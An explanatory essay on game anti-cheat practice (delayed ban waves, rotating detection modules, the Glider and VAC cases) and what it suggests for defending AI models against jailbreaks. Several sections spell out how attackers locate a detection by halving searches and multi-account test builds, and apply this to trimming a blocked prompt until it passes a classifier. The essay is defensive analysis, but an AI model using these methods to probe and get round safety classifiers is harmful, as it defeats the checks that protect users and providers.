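# Delayed ban waves and withheld feedback: game anti-cheat practice and its use against AI jailbreaks

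## Cheats, jailbreaks and what enforcement reveals

Some online game companies wait before banning players who cheat. They detect the offence, leave the account alone for days or weeks, and then close many accounts together. Players call this a ban wave, and its main purpose is to stop the people who write cheating software from working out how their program was detected. AI providers face similar opponents, users who search for wording that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Providers usually respond with a refusal within seconds. Whether they would do better to stay quiet and act later depends on what each kind of attacker can see, how much harm happens during the wait, and how easily a banned user can come back.

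### Cheats and the people who sell them

A cheat is software that gives one player an unfair advantage over the others. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) includes any program that manipulates the game on the player's own computer, the player's inputs or the picture on the screen. The main cheats in shooting games are aimbots and wallhacks. An aimbot aims the player's weapon automatically, and current ones imitate human mouse movements because a crosshair that snaps from head to head looks suspicious. A wallhack reads opponents' positions from the game's memory and draws them on the screen, so the player can see them through walls. In other games, the usual cheat is a bot or script that plays part or all of the game for its owner, such as by dodging every attack or repeating a dull task all night to build up an account.

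Cheaters turn up in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across Riot Games' shooter VALORANT and its team strategy game League of Legends, according to *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*. Its author, Phillip Koskinas, works on Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard. His figure counts only cheaters whom Riot eventually banned, so it leaves out anyone the company missed. *Vanguard x LoL*, which Koskinas wrote under the screen name mirageofpenguins, reported that before Vanguard came to League of Legends, as many as one game in 15 had a script or bot in it, and one in five in some regions.

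Most cheaters do not write their own software. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 websites, mostly in Europe and North America, that openly sell cheat subscriptions for roughly $10 to $240 a month. Based on the sites' traffic, and assuming that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy something, as in ordinary online shops, it estimated that together they have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earn $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The method is rough, but payment records from one lawsuit suggest that it underestimates sales. The seller Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the method gave 3,699 at most. Sellers can trade openly because cheating in games is not a crime in most countries, with South Korea and China as notable exceptions.

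Customers want an aimbot that won't lose them their accounts, so sellers depend on the word "undetected". Most of the sites that Collins and colleagues examined have a status page showing whether each cheat works and whether anti-cheat programs recognise it, and many also publish customer reviews. A seller whose customers lose their accounts can expect to lose their subscriptions too. The researchers followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days. Cheats for VALORANT were listed as working only half the time on average, against 86% for Valve's shooter Counter-Strike 2, whose anti-cheat program did much worse in their tests. Across 11 games, the average price of a cheat had a correlation of 0.948 with the technical strength of the anti-cheat program, and almost none with the number of players. Eleven games are a small sample, and the sellers write the status pages themselves, but the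 results make sense because staying undetected is the expensive part of the product.

In the same data, five cheats went offline after an update to the shooter The Finals tightened its anti-cheat policy, and they returned after two to seven days. Some of that downtime may have been ordinary repair work, since any update can break a cheat by changing the game's code. A cheat can also go offline because of a new detection, meaning a specific check the operator uses to recognise it. The time from the check going live to the cheat maker working around it is the detection lifetime, which operators want to be long.

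Koskinas reports that people other than sellers now write cheats with AI coding agents, and that many of these programs are unique to one user.

### What an anti-cheat program does, and what a ban takes away

Part of an anti-cheat program runs on the player's machine. It checks that nobody has altered the game's files, looks for foreign code inside the running game, and scans other programs for known cheats. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, says its Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) recognises cheats by their signatures, meaning telltale sequences in their code. Many anti-cheat programs also install a driver in the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system, because a cheat that sits there can feed false information to any ordinary program above it. Seven of the 11 games that Collins and colleagues tested had such a driver. All these defences are vulnerable because the attacker owns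 the computer and can take their code apart at leisure.

The other part runs on the game's server, where the cheat maker cannot read it. A well-built server calculates the state of the game itself and rejects impossible actions reported by a player's machine, such as a spell cast before it is ready. It can also analyse behaviour statistically, as Riot does in VALORANT, where it removes the most blatant aimbot users almost instantly. But mirageofpenguins estimates that the best models catch only 30 to 50% of aimbots from the player's inputs alone. Wallhacks barely show up in that data because they give the player information without controlling the mouse. Operators therefore also need the part that cheat makers can read.

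A ban shuts an account out of some or all of a game. The terms vary by operator, and Valve's are strict. A VAC ban is permanent, and Valve hears no appeals, though it lifts bans it finds mistaken. The player can no longer join protected servers for that game or, in some cases, for a group of related games. The player also cannot transfer the account's games or items to another account. Valve tells developers that the ban appears on the player's public profile.

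How much a ban hurts depends on account replacement time, which is how long a banned user needs to return with a new account, and by extension on what that costs. League of Legends is free to play, and before Vanguard a ready-made account at level 30 cost about $1.99 because bots had done the levelling. Some cheaters steal accounts instead. Operators try to raise the price by banning the computer as well. Vanguard can identify a machine by its security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. Koskinas notes that a cheater can swap a plug-in chip in ten minutes for $5, but if the chip is built into the processor, the cheater has to replace the processor.

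### Refusals, jailbreaks, classifiers and accounts

AI providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions to make a weapon of mass destruction. The refusal is usually immediate and plainly worded, so the user knows exactly which request failed.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. It may wrap the request in a story, assign the model a role, put the text into code, or split the task into pieces that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, which makes it the most valuable kind and the closest equivalent to a game cheat that one person writes and thousands use.

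Many providers add a classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. When it detects harm, it produces a flag, a record that the exchange looks dangerous. The provider can then block the answer, which the user will notice, or store the flag and let the conversation continue. Classifiers miss some harmful exchanges and flag some innocent ones. These false positives can deprive ordinary users of useful answers or, if the provider bans on flags alone, of their accounts.

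People normally use a provider's model through an account tied to an email address and sometimes to a phone number or payment card. Developers also get a key that lets their software send thousands of requests. The account lets the provider link separate exchanges and impose a penalty later. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has no account for the provider to track or ban.

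### The loop

Cheat makers and jailbreakers both work by trial and error. They don't need to understand the defence, but they do need feedback, meaning anything they can observe that shows whether an attempt was detected or succeeded. Chavez describes this process from the defender's side in *Vanguard x VALORANT*. If Riot banned cheaters immediately, a cheat maker could alter the cheat, get a new account and see whether a ban followed, repeating this until they knew what had triggered the ban. They could then go back to selling the cheat as undetected.

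Suppose a cheat has 16 parts, the anti-cheat program recognises exactly one of them, and bans are instant. The maker switches off eight parts and plays a match. If a ban follows, the detected part is among the eight still running; if not, it is among the eight switched off. Each match halves the number of possible parts, so four matches are enough to find the detected one (2⁴ = 16). This uses at most four accounts, which would cost $7.96 at the old League of Legends price, and the maker doesn't need to look at the anti-cheat code.

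The same search works on a blocked prompt, with less effort. The jailbreaker deletes half the text, sends the rest, and checks whether it is still blocked. One refusal rarely gets an account closed, so each test takes only a minute of typing. The jailbreaker does face an extra constraint, because the shortened prompt must pass the classifier and still get the model to comply.

Riot's experience in 2023 suggests that cheat makers do learn from bans in this way. The company hid a series of checks in League of Legends, and mirageofpenguins writes that each was good for one use, because the first bans based on it drew close scrutiny and the cheating community soon found the check. Makers don't have to run the tests themselves, because their customers are running them all day. Antipov (2026), in *Читеры в панике*, reported from Russia on a scare of this sort in Counter-Strike 2. From October 9,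 2026, players described VAC intervening during matches, and within days sellers were telling customers to stay out of ranked play, though Valve had announced nothing. The alarm may have been exaggerated, because one forum poster put the chance of a ban at 99.9% without any data, and some interruptions lead only to a suspension of a day or so. Still, the sellers had noticed a change and worked out which of their customers were at risk from enforcement alone.

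### What a defender can hide

A defender who wants to detect an attack without alerting the attacker, and act on it later, has three separate things to conceal. Concealing some of them protects the defender better than concealing others.

One thing an enforcer can withhold is how detection works. Valve keeps detailed records of every VAC ban, but its policy is not to tell a banned player which program triggered it. Valve's reason, given in *I've been VAC banned*, is that the information would help only cheat developers. AI providers do something similar when they refuse a request without saying which phrase set off the classifier. Secrecy about the method makes the attacker's first guess harder but does little against the halving search, which needs only a yes or no.

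A defender can go further and hide the detection itself. Games do this through silent mitigation, which limits what a detected cheater can do without telling them. According to Collins and colleagues, cheat forums suggest that the anti-cheat system of Call of Duty: Warzone puts suspected cheaters into matches with other players it rates as untrustworthy. The AI counterpart would be a decoy answer, a harmless or useless reply made to look like a successful jailbreak. Both methods remove the yes-or-no signal, at least until the attacker notices that the matches or answers have become strange.

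The last is when detection happened. When a ban is delayed until some time after detection, the attacker learns that the account was caught, but not which match or which version of the cheat was responsible. Riot Games delays bans even in League of Legends, where the number of games a cheater plays before a ban has dropped from more than 45 to fewer than ten. Its *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* describes most of the remaining delay as deliberate.

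Delay slows the search for the detected part but doesn't make it impossible. The maker of the 16-part cheat could run four accounts at once, each with a different half of the parts switched on, and identify the detected part from which accounts were banned after a single wait, provided that nothing else got them banned in the meantime. The operator gains the length of the wait, but the cheater keeps spoiling matches until the ban arrives. Some of that damage is reversible. When Chavez wrote, Riot was building a feature to give players back the ranking points they had lost to cheaters. An AI provider that detects a jailbreak but lets it succeed and delays the ban has no such remedy, because the user already has the answer.

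## Changing the detection code so that cheat makers cannot study it

If an operator installs all its checks along with the game, a cheat maker can list everything the program looks for and alter the cheat before any customer has played a match. The maker risks no accounts this way, so delaying bans would not slow the work. Operators can't keep the code from cheat makers entirely, but they can make each copy hard to get and soon out of date.

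### How an operator keeps its checks moving

Operators usually leave the important checks out of the installed game. When the player connects, the operator's server sends a small piece of code, called a module, that contains one or more checks. The module runs in the computer's memory, reports back, and leaves no file behind when the game closes. To copy it, a cheat maker has to be online with a working account and save the contents of memory while the module is there. Blocking the module doesn't work. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a game using VAC disconnects any computer that prevents VAC from running.

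If the detection module carries a list of cheat signatures, anyone who captures the module can read the list. The module can instead send back the contents of part of memory, or a hash of them (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents), and leave the comparison to the server. Someone who captures that module can learn which parts of memory the operator checks, but not which signatures it checks for.

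The operator then keeps replacing the modules with new checks, or with old checks in rewritten code, so that the cheat maker has to start the analysis again. It helps to do this without telling players. Blizzard, which makes the shooter Overwatch, doesn't announce updates to its detection because it wants to catch cheaters off guard.

An operator can also send a new check to only some of its players. Suppose a cheat has 5,000 customers who each play once a day, and the server sends the check to one session in 100, chosen at random. About 50 customers receive it on the first day. The cheat maker, running one session on each of ten test accounts, has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). But the check spreads slowly, and after a month about three-quarters of the customers still won't have received it. The maker could also get around this by having the cheat, which runs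 on all 5,000 computers, save any unfamiliar module and send it back. Neither Blizzard nor Valve advertises whether it staggers checks like this. Such secrecy is typical of the industry, and NCC Group's *Game Security* describes obscurity as one of its fundamental tools.

### Warden and the Glider bot

A lawsuit between Blizzard and MDY Industries, which sold a bot named Glider for Blizzard's online role-playing game World of Warcraft, made some of these details public. MDY Industries and Blizzard's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2008) lists the facts that both sides accepted, including how Warden, the game's anti-cheat program, works. One part of Warden scans the computer's memory and the game's files before the player logs in, and refuses entry if it finds the signature of a forbidden program. Another part stays in the game's memory during play and makes the player's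 computer report the contents of particular areas of that memory. If the report contains a known pattern, Blizzard can ban the account immediately.

Blizzard had described the process differently earlier in the case. Its *Responses to MDY's Statement of Facts in Support of Summary Judgment* (2008) states that the part of the detection code that runs during play recognises the cheat itself and only reports to the server which one it found. If so, the detection patterns were on the player's own machine, where a cheat maker could find them.

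Michael Donnelly, the programmer behind MDY, wrote Glider in March 2005 to play the game's early levels for him, and began selling it that summer for $15 to $25. It had no protection against detection at first. According to Judge Consuelo Callahan's appeal court opinion in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), Blizzard launched Warden in September 2005 and immediately used it to ban most Glider users. MDY modified the bot, advertised its new ability to avoid detection, and offered extra protection for $5 a month. After that, Warden caught Glider only occasionally. By September 2008, MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

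Donnelly managed this by reverse engineering Warden. Glider then renamed itself at random, scrambled the titles of its windows and removed itself from Windows' list of running programs. From January 2008, users could also start it after logging in, when the login scan had finished. Both sides agreed that MDY changed Glider every time Blizzard found a new way to detect it, and that thousands of Glider users had lost their accounts because of Warden's checks during play, so the new detections did work for a while.

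At least one of Blizzard's detections gave MDY serious trouble. Blizzard's *Motion for Summary Judgment and Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support* states that in November 2006 MDY paid an outsider $18,000 for the know-how to get past a detection it could not solve. That was the price of 720 to 1,200 licences, a small expense for a business that went on to sell 120,000. MDY then told customers in its list of frequently asked questions, reproduced as a court exhibit in MDY Industries (2007), that the version of December 12, 2006 was not detected. If both documents are right, this unusually good detection lasted only weeks after MDY paid for help, though Blizzard may have introduced it some time earlier. In the same answer, MDY warned that Blizzard could change its methods at any time and that users could not avoid this risk.

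Changing the code is expensive for the defender too, and Donnelly was counting on that. In a November 2005 email that Callahan quotes, he wrote that MDY wanted to "make it bad business" for Blizzard to keep altering its detection code. Blizzard told the court that Glider took up more of its resources than any other cheat and had drawn staff away from developing the game. Donnelly also wanted to make the changes risky, since Blizzard would not want to ban innocent customers or crash their games. Valve did once ban over 12,000 innocent players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, because Steam had updated one of the game's files after the game had loaded it. It reversed the bans and gave each player a free game and a second copy for a friend.

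MDY stayed in business through three years of new detections. In July 2008 the trial court ruled that selling Glider infringed Blizzard's copyright. Two weeks later, in its *Motion for a Permanent Injunction* (2008), Blizzard complained that MDY was still releasing updates to defeat its latest checks. In 2009 the court barred MDY from distributing the bot. The appeal court overturned the copyright ruling but agreed that MDY had broken the law by selling a tool for getting around Warden.

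### Thirteen days of a VAC check

MDY also relied on a server, which Glider had to contact before it would run. The server confirmed that the customer had paid, then supplied the memory locations of the game's data. Other cheat sellers also make their programs check for payment online, and Valve was briefly able to use those checks against them.

Gabe Newell, who runs Valve, described how its anti-cheat system, VAC, worked in a February 2014 Reddit post that several news sites quoted. When VAC found a cheat, it searched the computer's DNS cache, Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up internet addresses, to see whether the cheat had contacted a seller's payment server. VAC sent a hash of any match to Valve, whose servers checked it again and marked the player for a later ban. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users* reports that fewer than one in 1,000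 players' computers triggered the DNS check and that Valve was banning 570 cheaters as a result.

The method worked for 13 days, until cheat sellers got round it by altering the DNS cache on their customers' computers. It caught about 44 cheaters a day, and if that rate had held, a check that lasted twice as long would have caught twice as many. The 13 days is Newell's own figure for one check, and Valve may have had others that lasted much longer or failed sooner. Valve would have had no reason to talk about the ones that were still working. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours* reports that Newell said he was revealing the method only because it had stopped working.

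Newell was responding to a rumour that HITB's *Valve DNS privacy flap exposes murky world cheat prevention* traces to an image from a cheating forum. The image appeared to show part of a VAC module that had been decompiled, or turned back into readable code. Reddit users concluded that VAC was hashing every address in the DNS cache, and some believed that Valve was collecting the whole list. Newell said that Valve received only the entries that matched a cheat seller's server. The fragment showed that VAC examined the cache, but not whether it sent anything to Valve. Even an incomplete module like this can reveal to a cheat seller which part of the computer to tamper with.

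Newell also suggested that cheat makers might be spreading such rumours because turning players against VAC could take less work than writing code to beat it. He admitted that VAC looks frightening because it is obscure and sneaky by design. An operator that keeps sending secret code to people's computers needs a good deal of their trust.

### What happened when Riot stopped shipping updates

Riot halts all releases during its company-wide holiday break, so Vanguard gets no new detections until staff return. Koskinas's *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* charts the share of ranked VALORANT games with a cheater in each of six regions over the break at the end of 2024. The spikes coincided almost exactly with the freeze, and the share briefly reached 10% in Brazil. Once updates resumed, the share fell back below 1% worldwide, and between January 10 and 13 Riot was banning almost seven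 accounts a minute, its highest sustained rate on record.

This is good evidence that an anti-cheat program becomes less effective within weeks if nobody updates it. It is weaker evidence for secrecy, because Riot had stopped shipping all new detections, so the chart doesn't separate the effect of hiding a check from the effect of having one. Most of the cheating in Brazil came from pixelbots, simple programs that watch the screen for an enemy's outline and move the mouse towards it. Koskinas calls them easy to detect. Riot's problem seems to have been that it couldn't send out new checks, rather than that cheat makers had studied the old ones.

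The holidays may also have contributed, because players, including cheaters, had more free time and Riot was working at reduced capacity. A chart of earlier breaks would help separate the effect of the holidays from that of the pause in updates, as would a chart from a year in which Riot kept updating through the holidays. Riot may eventually have the second chart, because Koskinas says it will try to prepare surprise updates in advance for future breaks.

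### Why the code gets out anyway

Even a module sent during play has to run on the cheat maker's own computer. According to Blizzard, sophisticated cheats now run as kernel drivers or as hypervisors, a layer of software underneath the operating system. From there a cheat maker can watch a module arrive, copy it and study it without the module detecting it. Sending the module late, erasing it afterwards and giving it to fewer players make the maker wait longer or work harder for a copy, but they can't keep it secret permanently. An operator using this method therefore extends the time that detection works, and has to keep working to extend it further. A maker who never obtains the module can still run the halving search on bans.

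AI providers can hide their detection code more easily than game companies can, because a provider's classifier normally runs on the provider's own servers. The user's computer only sends and receives text, so a jailbreaker has no module to capture or decompile and can study the classifier only by probing it and observing its answers. The closest equivalent in games is server-side anti-cheat. For an AI provider, frequently replacing the classifier would mainly make jailbreakers' knowledge of the old one obsolete.

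## Delaying and batching bans

A cheat maker without the detection code can still learn about it from the bans it triggers. Delaying those bans and issuing them in batches makes them harder to interpret.

### From detection to ban

Valve delays bans as a matter of policy. According to *Goals and methodology*, its guide for developers who use VAC in their games, the system is meant to punish cheaters heavily and to make it hard for the cheating community to know whether VAC is currently detecting a given cheat.

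A game's developer first reports a cheat, since Valve doesn't look for cheats itself. Valve studies the cheat and adds it to a database. VAC then scans the computers of players on protected servers, and when it finds something in the database, Valve marks the account. The player notices nothing and can keep playing. A few days later Valve enforces the ban, and protected servers for that game start to reject the account.

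Players see a ban wave when Valve enforces many of these marks together. If one player trips a check on the 3rd of the month, another on the 9th and a third on the 16th, and Valve bans all three on the 20th, the bans look the same from outside. Valve doesn't tell the players when it detected them, so they can't work out which matches led to the bans, even by comparing notes.

It isn't clear how long Valve waits before banning a detected cheater. Valve's guide puts the wait at a few days, and Valve Developer Community describes a variable wait, usually a few days to a week. The fan-written Counter-Strike Wiki gives three to four weeks. Valve may have changed the length over the years, and it has little reason to publish the current one.

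When Valve introduced VAC in 2002, it banned players almost as soon as it detected a cheat, according to the Counter-Strike Wiki. Those first bans lasted 24 hours, and Valve later lengthened them to a year and then to five years. Valve put the second version, VAC2, on a group of test servers in June 2005 (*Client Update*, 2005), and by August servers for games on the older Half-Life engine were using it by default (*Product Update*, 2005). With VAC2, bans became permanent and came after a delay. According to the Counter-Strike Wiki, the reason for the delay was that a new cheat passes from user to user, so an operator that waits will catch more of them. Neither of Valve's two notices mentions a delay, so this account of the original motive rests on what fans have written. Because Valve made bans permanent at the same time, a comparison of cheating before and after 2005 couldn't isolate the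 effect of waiting.

By 2011, VAC was known for banning cheaters in waves. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) described the waves as an extra attempt to slow the arms race between cheats and detection. Valve has since moved partly back toward immediate enforcement. In Counter-Strike 2, VAC Live cancels a match when it detects a cheater. This spares the other players from finishing a spoiled game, but it also lets the cheat's maker learn within minutes that the cheat was detected.

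### Why operators wait

Riot has defended its delays in the most detail. Chavez writes that Vanguard often recognises a cheater immediately, but that Riot doesn't want the number of matches played before a ban to fall to zero. If bans came that quickly, cheat makers could test each change on a fresh account. Riot would still catch them eventually, but each of its checks would stop working sooner.

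mirageofpenguins describes this as a trade-off between two measurements that Riot keeps. Time to action is the number of games a cheater plays before the ban. Time to detection is the number of days a cheat, or a new version of one, circulates before Riot has a check for it. Riot estimates the second by looking at the accounts and computers that a new check catches for the first time, and taking the age of the oldest. If Riot bans too quickly, the cheat maker updates sooner and Riot has to find the new version, so an improvement in time to action can make time to detection worse.

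The launch of VALORANT on game consoles shows how fast cheaters can respond. Console cheaters mostly use a device that disguises a mouse and keyboard as a controller. Riot had no data on these cheaters, so its own staff cheated in internal test matches to produce some. The first ban went out within hours of the test release on June 14, others soon followed, and players posted about them. That weekend, Riot saw cheaters trying to adapt. Chavez doesn't say whether the quick bans gave them the clues they needed, and they would probably have experimented anyway. But Riot had never detected console cheaters before, and it also gained a lot from acting early because the first weekend gave it far more data for improving its checks.

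Ban waves can happen without deliberate delay. Blizzard says the most sophisticated Overwatch cheats take extra effort to analyse. When it finishes a new way to detect one, it bans tens of thousands of accounts at once. It bans around a thousand accounts a week between waves, so the wave of more than 10,000 that it announced with this explanation equalled about ten weeks of ordinary bans. Blizzard may have been unable to recognise most of those accounts until shortly before it banned them. Waves can also result from staff holidays. Riot banned 35,000 League of Legends cheaters in under 48 hours after one summer break. A cheat maker therefore can't tell from a sudden wave whether the operator has known about the cheat for a month or a day.

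Waves also make it harder for sellers to lie to their customers. An anonymous game company employee told Vice that when a single customer loses an account, the seller blames that person for "playing too obvious". The excuse is much less convincing when most of the customers lose their accounts on the same day. This is a reason to batch bans rather than to delay them, although batching necessarily delays some bans.

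Waiting also gives an operator time to check its work and catch faulty detections. In a statement published by Wowhead, a World of Warcraft news site, Blizzard said it has to prove to itself that nobody is at the keyboard before it acts against a suspected bot. In 2023, a new feature in AMD's graphics driver triggered false VAC bans in Counter-Strike 2, which Valve later reversed. An operator that marks accounts before banning them could notice a jump in marks on the day of a driver release and investigate before anyone lost an account.

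The delay harms other players, as Chavez admits, and it can also help cheat sellers. According to Riot Games' *ANTI-CHEAT UPDATE // WINTER 2023* (2023), even the short time before a ban is long enough for sellers to record footage of the cheat working. They reuse the footage as advertising, and the customers it attracts soon lose their accounts and get no refund.

### What a wait hides from the cheat maker

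Delay doesn't stop a cheat maker from testing several accounts at once. If a cheat has eight features and the anti-cheat program recognises one of them, the maker needs only three versions, called builds, each on its own account. Build A contains features 5, 6, 7 and 8, build B contains 3, 4, 7 and 8, and build C contains 2, 4, 6 and 8. Feature 1 is in none of them. Each feature would lead to a different combination of bans, so the maker can tell which one was detected from which accounts are banned.

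| Accounts banned | Detected feature |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A | 5 |
| A and C | 6 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A, B and C | 8 |

This takes a few minutes with instant bans and three weeks with a three-week delay. The maker could use the three weeks to rewrite several features at once, in case one of them is being detected.

Real tests can give misleading results, which helps the operator. If the anti-cheat program recognises both feature 2 and feature 3, it catches builds B and C, and the maker wrongly concludes from the table that it detected feature 4. The maker rewrites feature 4, releases the cheat and has to wait three weeks to discover the mistake. If the program recognises something all the builds share, such as the driver that loads the cheat, it catches all three, and the maker wrongly blames feature 8. The maker can avoid the first mistake by testing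 each feature on its own account, which takes eight accounts instead of three, and the second by adding an account that runs the loader with no features.

Running several test accounts is harder in games that also ban computers. Riot issues delayed suspensions to accounts that it links to an earlier offender, and such a suspension is not evidence that Riot detected the build the account was running. To avoid these suspensions, the cheat maker has to disguise the hardware before creating each new account or use a separate machine. Chavez calls the routine of randomising hardware, creating an account and playing through the tutorial "a bit tedious".

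The length of the wait matters less than whether the cheat maker can predict it. If an operator always banned exactly 21 days after detection, the maker could run a different build each day on a single account, then count back 21 days from the ban to find which build was detected. VAC's variable wait prevents this, and so does a ban wave, because all the accounts in it are banned on the same date regardless of when each was detected.

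An operator can go further and randomly leave some detected accounts unbanned. mirageofpenguins describes a related aim at Riot, which moves its most secret detection work to the server so that it can hide its methods behind bans that look arbitrary. If the operator spares half of all detected accounts, one surviving account is weak evidence that a build is clean, because an account on a detected build also has a 50% chance of surviving. If the maker runs five accounts on each build, the chance that the operator spares all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a build with no bans is probably clean. That takes 15 accounts instead of three. If feature 8 is the detected one, five accounts per build give the correct reading on all three builds 91% of the time, and six per build, or 18 in total, raise that to 95%.

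Delay therefore makes the maker's test take longer, and randomness makes it need more accounts. At the old League of Legends price, 18 accounts would have cost $35.82, which anyone selling a cheat by subscription could easily have paid. In a game that has to be bought for each account, the same test would require 18 copies. Randomness also has a drawback for the operator, since half the cheaters it has identified keep playing. If it bans them in a later wave instead of sparing them for good, the maker only has to wait for that wave, so randomness just adds more delay.

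### A simple model of the cycle

Whether delay reduces cheating depends on how much longer it keeps a detection working and how quickly banned cheaters return. The following formula is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it puts the main quantities in one place:

Share of time cheaters are active = R/(L + R) + L/(L + R) × D/(D + A)

A detection works for L days (the detection lifetime), and the operator then needs R days to build a new one, so a full cycle lasts L + R days. Cheaters play freely during the R days. During the L days, each cheater plays for D days (the ban delay) and then spends A days getting a new account.

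Suppose an operator needs 30 days to build a check that detects a cheat. If it bans players as soon as the check flags them, the cheat's maker finds the check within two days. If it waits 14 days before each ban, the check lasts 60 days.

| | Detection lifetime (L) | Ban delay (D) | Active if replacement takes 10 days | Active if replacement takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant bans | 2 days | 0 days | 94% | 94% |
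| Delayed bans | 60 days | 14 days | 72% | 96% |

With a ten-day replacement time, delay lowers the share from 94% to 72%. With a one-day replacement time, it raises the share slightly, because cheaters play for 14 days, miss one and start again. Delay breaks even at a replacement time of about a day and a half. Delay also stops helping if the operator can build detections quickly. If a new detection takes three days instead of 30, and replacement takes ten, the formula gives 60% with or without delay.

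The formula can understate the effect of instant bans because it counts banned cheaters as playing again as soon as the detection fails, although someone banned on the first day would still need ten days to get a new account. If the check catches every cheater on its first day, each of them misses ten days out of 32 and is active for 69% of the time. The same calculation for a cheater under delayed bans gives 67%, so the advantage of waiting almost disappears. The original 94% is correct if the instant check catches only one cheater in five before it fails.

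Catching one in five may be realistic, because some cheaters don't play every day and the operator may send a new check to only a few players at a time. In the earlier example, a check sent to one session in 100 would find about 1,300 of the cheat's 5,000 customers within a month, but only 50 on the first day. Banning those 50 at once would warn the seller and save the accounts of the rest. In the model, delay therefore helps mainly by giving the check time to reach more cheaters, but it only gives those already identified more time to cheat.

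Replacement times differ widely between games. Valve tells developers that a banned player can return only with a new Steam account and another copy of the game. Blackburn and colleagues point out that the player also has to abandon the old account's whole library. Call of Duty: Warzone, a free shooter, is closer to the one-day case. Activision began requiring an active phone number in May 2020, and people responded by selling accounts with numbers already attached. Bot farms in World of Warcraft also return quickly. In Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2*, Blizzard's developers said that players often see more bots after a ban wave because the farms are starting over with new accounts.

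### When to use a secret

Military planners have a similar problem. A state that has found an unknown flaw in a rival's computers can exploit it now, and perhaps lose it when the rival notices, or save it for a more important moment and risk the rival fixing it first. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) models this choice. Its two central quantities are stealth, S, the probability that the flaw will still be usable in the next period if the state uses it now, and persistence, P, the probability that it will still be usable if the state doesn't.

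The owner knows what is at stake today and how often higher or lower stakes come up, but not when. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. With s for the current stakes, G(T) for the average gain when the owner acts, and w for the discount on gains that come a period later, the value of the resource is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

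Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6, and with w at 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, it is best to wait for a 3 or higher, which gives a value of 5.77 against 5.47 for using the resource every year. If P is 1 and S is 0.5, it is best to wait for a 4 or higher, and the gain is larger, 7.69 against 6.36. If the resource survives equally well whether or not the owner uses it, there is no reason to wait. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. If the six faces pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with P and S back at 0.8 and 0.4, the same formula moves the threshold from the third face to the fourth and gives a value of 20.3, against 16.4 for constant use.

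For an anti-cheat team, the resource is a detection, and using it means banning people. A detection usually has low stealth, since bans expose it, and may have high persistence if the team marks accounts without banning them. Both favour waiting, but the stakes favour early bans because cheating does roughly the same damage every week. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an owner facing constant stakes, such as a criminal exploiting stolen credit card data, should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

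Unlike these criminals, an operator that delays doesn't lose its opportunity, because it can still ban a marked account later. Suppose a check finds 1,000 new accounts a month and has a 90% chance of lasting another month if the operator stays silent, but only a 20% chance after a round of bans. If the operator bans every month, it catches an average of 1,250 accounts before the check fails. If it waits until the end of the third month, it catches an average of 2,710 (1,000 + 900 + 810), even if the check fails immediately afterwards. By then, however, the earliest of those accounts have been cheating for three months. The stakes in games also rise at times, most obviously before a tournament. Two professional Counter-Strike teams were out of the DreamHack event in 2014 after VAC caught members of each, though there is no sign that Valve chose the timing.

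A post on a University of Kent blog complained that Axelrod and Iliev's model requires its users to guess probabilities and to measure things nobody can measure. The criticism applies less strongly to a game company than to an army, because the company can estimate stealth by recording how many new accounts each check finds per week and how sharply that number falls after a wave. Persistence is harder to estimate, because a falling count may mean either that the cheat maker has found the check or that customers have lost interest.

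### What a wave still gives away

On Monday, September 28, 2020, Activision banned around 20,000 Warzone accounts. People familiar with the matter told Vice that the company had detected EngineOwning, a cheat sold by subscription (*Activision Bans Around 20,000 ‘Call Of Duty: Warzone’ Cheaters*, 2020). By Tuesday the seller's website listed the cheat as "detected". The site's administrator said the developers would keep working on the detection, according to PC Gamer's *20,000 Call of Duty: Warzone cheaters were banned on Monday* (2020). The developers could tell from the bans that Activision had recognised their cheat, but not how it had done so.

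A seller can learn more from a wave by comparing customers. One EngineOwning user complained on the seller's forum of losing an account a little over a month after they stopped using the cheat. If that was true, Activision had either been detecting the cheat for at least a month or had kept old data and searched it with a new check. A seller whose program contacts a payment server each time it starts, as Glider's did, would know when each customer last ran the cheat and which version they had. If everyone who stopped before August 10 kept their accounts and almost everyone who played after August 20 lost theirs, the detection probably began between those dates, and the seller could look at what had changed in that period. A bigger wave gives the seller more customers to compare. An operator could make the comparison less reliable by leaving some accounts for a later wave.

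Activision banned one of the wave's best-known targets, the Twitch streamer Nick Wagner, in the middle of a match on Monday, but he was playing again on a friend's account on Tuesday. The seller recovered too. On February 2, 2021, Activision banned more than 60,000 accounts. A source quoted in PC Gamer's *Call of Duty: Warzone bans 60,000 cheaters in one massive wave* (2021) said the bans had caught everyone who had used EngineOwning since the September wave. The seller's website then described the cheat as "updating", according to Vice.

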